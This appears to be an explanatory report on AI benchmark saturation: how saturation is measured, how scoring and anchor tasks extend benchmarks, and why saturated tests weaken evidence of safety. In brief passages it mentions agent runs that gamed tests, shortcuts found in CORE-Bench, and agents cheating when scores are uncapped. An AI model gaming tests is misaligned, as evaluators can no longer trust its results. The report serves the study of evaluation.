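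Their saturation index compares the gap between the best score, *s*₁, and the fifth best, *s*₅, with the noise expected in that gap:

SE(*s*) = √(*s*(1 − *s*)/√*n*)

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / √(SE(*s*₁)² + SE(*s*₅)²)

saturation index = exp(−*R*²)

Here *n* is the number of test questions. The usual standard error divides by *n*, but Akhtar and colleagues use √*n* so that benchmarks with hundreds of thousands of questions don't dominate the comparison. The index approaches 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of 0.7 to 0.9 high saturation and anything above 0.9 very high.

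In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 20 agents on CORE-Bench v1.1, whose 39 tasks require an agent to reproduce results from published research. The best agent scored 100% and the fifth best 97.4%. The formula gives a standard error of zero for the perfect score and 6.3 points for the other. *R* is therefore 2.6/6.3, or 0.41, and the index is exp(−0.16), or 0.85, which counts as high saturation.

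The result is sensitive to small choices. Using *n* instead of √*n* lowers the index to 0.36, which is only moderate. Five agents tied at 97.4%, but four of them were GPT-5.4 with different settings. If each model counts only once, at its best score, the fifth-best model has 89.7% and the index is 0.49. Akhtar and colleagues found the same sensitivity across benchmarks. When they replaced √*n* with *n*, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of five. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular one is saturated.

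The index also can't distinguish a ceiling effect from a floor effect, because it treats the best score so far as the ceiling. For example, the leading models' scores of 0.1% to 0.5% at ARC-AGI-3's launch would have given an index of about 0.98.

### What delays saturation

Akhtar and colleagues calculated the index for 60 text benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. They then checked whether features that people expect to delay saturation actually do.

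| Feature | Result |
|---|---|
| Private test questions | No clear difference |
| Open-ended answers instead of multiple choice | No clear difference |
| Questions not made from templates | No clear difference |
| Several languages | Less saturation, but these benchmarks were younger |
| Questions chosen or written by experts | Less saturation at similar ages |
| More questions | Less saturation |

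About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age and the number of questions had the most consistent effects in an analysis of all the features together.

The effect of test size is partly built into the index's formula. With 100 times as many questions and the same scores, CORE-Bench's index would fall from 0.85 to 0.19. That drop partly reflects a real gain, since a larger test can detect smaller differences, but adding questions doesn't make a test harder.

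The finding on private questions is weakly supported because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. It is still plausible, since agents that can't memorize the answers to private tasks can still become able to solve them.

### Ties among the leading agents

Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, argue that much of what looks like saturation comes from the scoring. They reanalyzed published runs from eight benchmarks and found two separate problems with pass-or-fail grading. It provides too little information to distinguish agents of similar ability, and it gives no credit for exceeding the pass mark.

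SWE-bench Verified shows a ceiling effect. In September 2024, the top ten agents' scores spanned 19.2 percentage points. Two years later they spanned 3.6, and none of the 45 pairs of agents differed significantly. The largest gap between neighbors in the ranking was 1.4 points, but the test could reliably detect only gaps of about 6.3 points or more. Detecting a 1.4-point gap would require about 10,000 tasks, roughly 20 times as many as the benchmark has.

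Errors in grading are larger than these gaps. The stronger tests from *SWE-ABS* reject 17.7% of the median agent's passing fixes, and the share ranges from 10.8% to 23.2% among the top 30 agents. With the stronger tests, the number of agents that the benchmark couldn't separate from the leader fell from 23 to five. But the tests didn't help to order agents next to each other in the ranking. They reversed 8 of the 18 neighboring pairs that had different scores, about as many as deleting the same share of passes at random would reverse.

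It is hard to say whether SWE-bench Verified is saturated or has only stagnated. Each of the top ten agents solved between 76% and 80% of the tasks, and together they solved 91%, so there seems to be room for improvement. But the faulty tasks that OpenAI found may limit an agent without inside knowledge to about 84%.

### A higher pass mark or credit above it

The second problem is clearest on ALE-Bench, which consists of 40 programming contests. Contestants look for the best solution to an optimization problem, so a run earns a contest score instead of a pass or a failure. Using the official scores, Dong and colleagues could separate the top ten models into three groups. When they instead counted a run as a pass if it beat the median human contestant, all ten models fell into one group, and five of them passed 39 of the 40 contests. Nearly half of all runs beat the median human, and pass-or-fail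 grading discarded the differences between those runs.

Raising the pass mark is the obvious solution. To test it, the researchers split the models into 46 released by the end of 2025 and 95 released later, then applied several scoring rules to each set.

| Scoring rule | Groups in earlier top ten | Groups in later top ten | Earlier models with zero on every contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass if better than the median human | 1 | 1 | 9% |
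| Pass if as good as the contest winner | 1 | 2 | 89% |
| Pass mark chosen to separate the earlier models | 2 | 1 | 0% |
| Partial credit up to the median human | 2 | 1 | 0% |
| Graded credit, with room above the median human | 2 | 3 | 0% |

Raising the pass mark shifts the range of ability that the benchmark can measure but does not widen it. Requiring a winning score separates the newer models but produces a floor effect for the older ones. Partial credit below the pass mark helps separate weaker models but not those that already exceed it. Only graded credit that extended above the median human score separated models within both the newer and older sets. With just 40 contests, the exact number of groups among the top ten models is uncertain, but the researchers are confident that the official and graded scores separate them into at least two.

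The comparison has limits. The researchers estimated the release dates of 63 of the 95 later models, though the result was the same for the other 32. They also changed only the pass mark, while a new version of a benchmark usually also adds tasks, which can widen the range if the builder keeps the old ones.

### The scoring formula

Dong and colleagues recommend this score for each task:

score = *G* × min(3, max(0, log(*J*/*J*_base) / log(*J*_ref/*J*_base)))

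Suppose the task is to speed up a program, and an expert made it four times as fast. *J* is the quantity the task measures, in this case the program's speed. *J*_base is a baseline that scores 0, and *J*_ref is the result of a person, expert or reference solution, which scores 1. *G* is 1 if the work is valid and 0 otherwise, so a fast program that gives wrong answers scores 0.

| Agent's result | Score |
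|---|---|
| No faster than before | 0 |
| 2 times as fast | 0.5 |
| 4 times as fast | 1 |
| 16 times as fast | 2 |
| 100 times as fast | 3 (3.3 without the limit) |

Logarithmic scoring gives equal credit for equal ratios, so each doubling of the program's speed earns half a point. It also stops a few tasks from dominating the average. On one ALE-Bench contest, scores varied by a factor of 10,000. When scores rose in proportion to contest results, 5% of the contests accounted for 79% of the total, compared with 11% under logarithmic scoring.

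The limit of 3 keeps weak references from inflating scores. On one task in SWE-fficiency, a benchmark about speeding up software, the expert's program was only 1.001 times as fast as the original. Without the limit, an agent that doubled the speed would earn almost 700 points for that task. Dong and colleagues recommend leaving out tasks like this and finding a better reference for other tasks where many agents reach the limit.

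The formula can also measure improvement across versions of a benchmark, because the baseline and reference stay fixed. But an extra point isn't worth the same to every user. A company that runs a program once a month may not care whether it takes one second or ten.

### Where graded credit didn't help

Graded credit helps mainly when many runs exceed the pass mark. In METR's data, only 3.7% of runs did, and the published results don't show by how much. On MLE-bench, a set of machine learning competitions, pass-or-fail grading separated the top ten into four groups, while graded credit gave only three because extreme results on a few tasks added noise. On SWE-fficiency, pass-or-fail and graded credit both gave four groups, while partial credit up to the expert's speed gave five. The benchmark's official score is also continuous, but it put them all in one group because its averaging method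 gives failed tasks too much weight.

Many tasks have no quantity to grade. Dong and colleagues read the tests of all 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found that only 18 compared a measured quantity with a threshold. They found no such tasks in samples of 20 to 30 from each of three other benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified. A bug fix either works or doesn't, although a builder can sometimes rewrite a task so that it grades speed or cost.

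The researchers then ran four models three times each on 13 of the Terminal-Bench tasks, changing the tests only to print the quantity. Three models, including Claude Opus 5, tied on passes. All their runs passed a task about speeding up a financial calculation, but Claude Opus 5's median speed-up was 10.9 times. The other two models' was 1.3 times, about the same as the reference solution's. That difference matters to anyone who wants fast code, but the evidence that graded credit gives a better overall ranking was weaker. Graded credit separated four of the six pairs of models, compared with three for pass-or-fail, and the extra separation was borderline.

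Printing the quantity also helped expose cheating, because the results of two runs that had gamed the tests stood out. But agents can gain more by cheating when the score has no upper limit near the reference, so the check that decides *G* has to be strong.

### Replacing a saturated benchmark or keeping it

When agents reach the ceiling, builders usually replace the benchmark with a harder one. This restores room for improvement, but the new scores can't be compared directly with the old ones. Dong and colleagues examined 57 reports that seven AI companies published with their leading models, and found that only a third of the agent results were comparable with those for the same company's previous leading model.

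Nadgir and colleagues argue that a saturated benchmark can still answer other questions, using CORE-Bench as their example. In transcripts of stronger agents, they found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20, flaws that weak agents had rarely got far enough to encounter. After they repaired or removed these tasks and added ten new ones, the leading agents still scored near 100%. Twelve agents also scored between 84% and 100% on 19 tasks drawn mostly from other fields, so the high scores don't seem to come only from tuning agents to the original tasks.

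GPT-5.3-Codex and one setting of GPT-5.4 both passed 97.4% of the tasks, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less.

Scores also depended on the pairing of model and scaffold. At the same setting, GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% with OpenAI's Codex scaffold and 51.3% with the benchmark's own scaffold, CORE-Agent. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with both CORE-Agent and another scaffold, OpenCode, but the results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Agents that fixed the cause of an error in the original research code succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% for those that rewrote the code. That comparison includes different tasks and agents, but the gap was similar on tasks where agents had tried both approaches.

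The study ran the test five more times with each of five agents. They passed 93% of these runs, but when asked how likely they were to be right, they answered 32% on average. None could tell its successes from its failures better than chance. A benchmark at its ceiling can therefore still reveal a serious weakness, since a user who can't rely on an agent's stated confidence has to check everything.

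Measuring reliability near the ceiling takes many runs. A rise from 97% to 99% cuts failures by two-thirds, which may matter a lot to a user. According to the formula for comparing two pass rates, detecting that rise takes about 765 runs per version, or about 20 on each of CORE-Bench's 39 tasks.

The researchers also measured how much an agent helps people. Five co-authors tried to reproduce results from 20 papers, in 25 sessions with GPT-5.4 and 25 without. Working alone took 2.1 times as long. The real difference may be larger, because five sessions without the agent hit the three-hour limit and none with it did. But the sample was small, the participants were co-authors, and there was no independent answer key to check whether the faster work was also correct. The agent did all the work after setup in 19 of its 25 sessions, so the experiment mostly measured automation rather than collaboration.

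These results support keeping a saturated benchmark to compare costs and scaffolds and to check that a new version of an agent hasn't become worse, but not to detect further gains in capability. An agent that could reproduce much harder studies would get the same score.

### Linking an old version to a new one

An evaluator who renews a task set needs to know whether a changed result comes from the agents or the tasks. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, describes METR's updated time horizons as growing about tenfold per year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The new tasks probably explain part of the difference, since METR's doubling times since 2023 correspond to growth of 4.6 times per year on its old suite and 6.9 times per year on its new one.

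Anchor tasks, which the evaluator keeps unchanged between versions, put both versions on one scale. Suppose an evaluator fits the Rasch model separately to each version's results and finds these difficulties for five anchors:

| Anchor | Old scale | New scale | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | −1.4 | 2.4 |
| B | 1.8 | −0.8 | 2.6 |
| C | 2.4 | −0.1 | 2.5 |
| D | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| E | 2.8 | −1.7 | 4.5 |

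Four of the anchors show that a value on the old scale is about 2.5 units higher than on the new one. Anchor E became two units easier relative to the others, perhaps because its solution leaked. Without E, an ability of 1.2 on the new scale equals 3.7 on the old one. If the best earlier agent had an ability of 2.9 on the old scale, the gain is 0.8 units. Including E raises the average difference between the scales to 2.9 and the apparent gain to 1.2, which overstates the progress by half. Evaluators should therefore use many anchors, keep them private, and drop any that drift from the rest.

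Anchor tasks also need a suitable difficulty. If the old agents almost always failed them or the new agents almost always pass them, the estimates of the tasks' difficulty are too uncertain to link the two scales.

If the versions share no tasks, the evaluator can run a few of the old agents on the new version. Dong and colleagues tried this by treating half of ALE-Bench as an old version and a harder half as a new one. Re-running three reference agents was almost as accurate as re-running every old model, with a difference of 1 to 3 points. The method works only if the old models are still available, and companies often withdraw them. It also needs reference agents that score well above zero on the harder version.

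### Joining many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index extends this idea to many benchmarks, using the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The method assigns each model a single capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, then predicts the score from the difference between capability and difficulty. This is the two-parameter model with whole benchmarks in place of tasks. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks on a common scale.

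Suppose a model scores 90% on an easy benchmark and 30% on a hard one, and both slopes are 1. Its capability is 2.2 units above the difficulty of the easy benchmark and 0.8 units below that of the hard one, so the two difficulties are 3 units apart. A newer model scores 60% on the hard benchmark, which puts its capability 0.4 units above that benchmark's difficulty and 3.4 units above the easy one's. The index can therefore compare the newer model with much older ones that took only the easy benchmark. As one benchmark saturates, harder ones provide most of the information about new models.

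The index depends on which benchmarks people run. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, but noted that these are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Models are easier to train in those fields because software can check their answers. Epoch found no acceleration on another benchmark, WeirdML V2, but it had only about a year of earlier data and might have missed it.

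The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* objects more broadly that benchmark scores may put models in roughly the right order without showing how much better one is than another. A small rise in score can correspond to a large gain in real capability, or the reverse. If this is right, linked scales can show that the new agent is better than the old one, but not that progress has doubled in speed. A unit on the Rasch scale does have a fixed meaning in odds of success, but only for tasks that fit the Rasch model, and it doesn't show what a gain is worth in practice.

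### The cost of harder tasks

Renewal also gets more expensive as agents improve. To get two human timings for each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours, an evaluator needs 50 × 2 × 32 = 3,200 hours of expert work. At $300 an hour, this costs almost $1 million, not counting the cost of building the tasks or running agents. This estimate assumes that every attempt succeeds. If a third of attempts fail after the full 32 hours, the evaluator needs 150 attempts and 4,800 hours to get 100 successful timings.

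Graders add to the work of building a task set. According to Dong and colleagues, OSWorld reports that each task's grader took twice as much effort as the task itself.

Agents keep improving while people build and time the tasks. Ten experts working full time would need eight weeks to complete 3,200 hours of timed work. If the whole project takes six months and time horizons double every 131 days, as METR estimated for the period since 2023, horizons will have grown 2.6 times when the tasks are ready. At the doubling time of 89 days since 2024, they will have grown about four times. An evaluator who wants tasks near the capability boundary at release should therefore make them about three or four times as long as the current horizon, and include some longer ones in case progress speeds up.

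Evaluators can save money by timing only some of the tasks and estimating the rest, but errors in those estimates affect the results most at the upper end of the scale.

### Evaluations written by models

Renewing task sets would take much less work if language models could design good evaluations. METR tested this in the work behind the November report by Kinniment and colleagues. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its researchers score them. Its employees considered none of them useful. In a related test of judgment, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

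This is less discouraging if the models designed few evaluations or the standard was high. If there were only ten, the true share of useful ones could still be as high as about 26%. The trial also has a floor effect if the result is only "useful" or "not useful", because models could improve a lot before they produce the first useful one. Separate scores, such as for the originality of the idea, the quality of the tasks and the accuracy of the grader, would show progress earlier.

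The result concerns designing a whole evaluation, including deciding what is worth measuring. It provides little evidence about narrower jobs that models already do. Dsouza and colleagues had models choose settings for a task template, and *SWE-ABS* used a model to write stronger tests. Dong and colleagues suggest letting models draft graders for people to check. For now, evaluators can probably use models to produce more tasks of a kind that people have designed, but not to decide what the next benchmark should measure.

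### When agents stop failing

Saturation has more serious consequences when someone relies on an agent's failures as evidence that it is safe. Once an agent passes every available test, evaluators can no longer use those tests to estimate an upper limit on what it can do. Passing them all doesn't show that the agent is dangerous, since the real activity may be much harder than the tests.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the model had already reached the ceiling of the company's tests of whether it could automate AI research. Anthropic based its decision not to apply a higher risk rating on a survey of 16 of its researchers, who said the model couldn't fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at the company.

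In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model had sometimes misread detailed instructions and made poor choices on an open-ended research task. Its results also fit the existing trend, and some information from Anthropic supported METR's judgment. METR said a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from the developer.

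Some evaluators expect that by mid-2027, if progress continues at its current rate, no score on a benchmark from 2026 or earlier will rule out dangerous capabilities. Harder tasks are expensive and slow to build, which supports this prediction. So does AISI's experience with Zero Energy, where every attempt failed before one new model release and every attempt succeeded after it.

Some hard tests still exist. GPT-6 Astra passed none of the challenges in Irregular's Elite set, and according to Newsroom America, METR's November update added tasks that would take people far longer than those in its original suite. Evaluators therefore have some more time before agents reach the ceiling, but nobody knows how much.

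Graded credit and cost comparisons can show which of two agents is better even when both pass every task, but finding the upper limit of an agent's abilities requires tasks that it fails.

Another way to address ceiling effects is to measure what people can do with an agent's help. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 for eight hours of active work on speeding up a model-training script. People using Fable 5 reached the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, working about 1.8 times as fast. This kind of test has no fixed pass mark, so it saturates more slowly, though a script can't be sped up indefinitely. But it compares two models on one task and doesn't establish an upper limit on what either can do. Studies with people also take long enough that a newer model may be released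 before they finish.

Evaluators can also ask the developer for inside information. In September, METR (2026) based its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly on Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic employee, scores on 212 benchmarks, and its own knowledge of earlier models. METR ran only a few tests of its own. For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) again combined a few tasks with information from Anthropic. It concluded that the model was substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks that software can check. METR was uncertain about full automation of AI research and development but thought it unlikely.

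This evidence addresses the question more directly than a benchmark score does, but outsiders can't easily check it. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summaries for Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, although METR approved the final text. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had much greater access and could freely share its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

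Unsolved problems can also serve as tests, since they have no human-made ceiling and no answer to memorize. Each one works only until someone publishes a solution, so evaluators should give a new batch to old and new agents at the same time. These problems are good for detecting progress, but failure on them is weak evidence of safety. An agent that can't prove an open conjecture may still be able to break into a company's network, which many people can already do.

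All of these methods can reassure people only while the agent lacks the dangerous ability. Once it has that ability, an accurate test will show it, and a harder test won't make the agent safer. The developer then has to argue that its safeguards, such as monitoring and restricted access, are strong enough, and evaluators have to test those safeguards instead.
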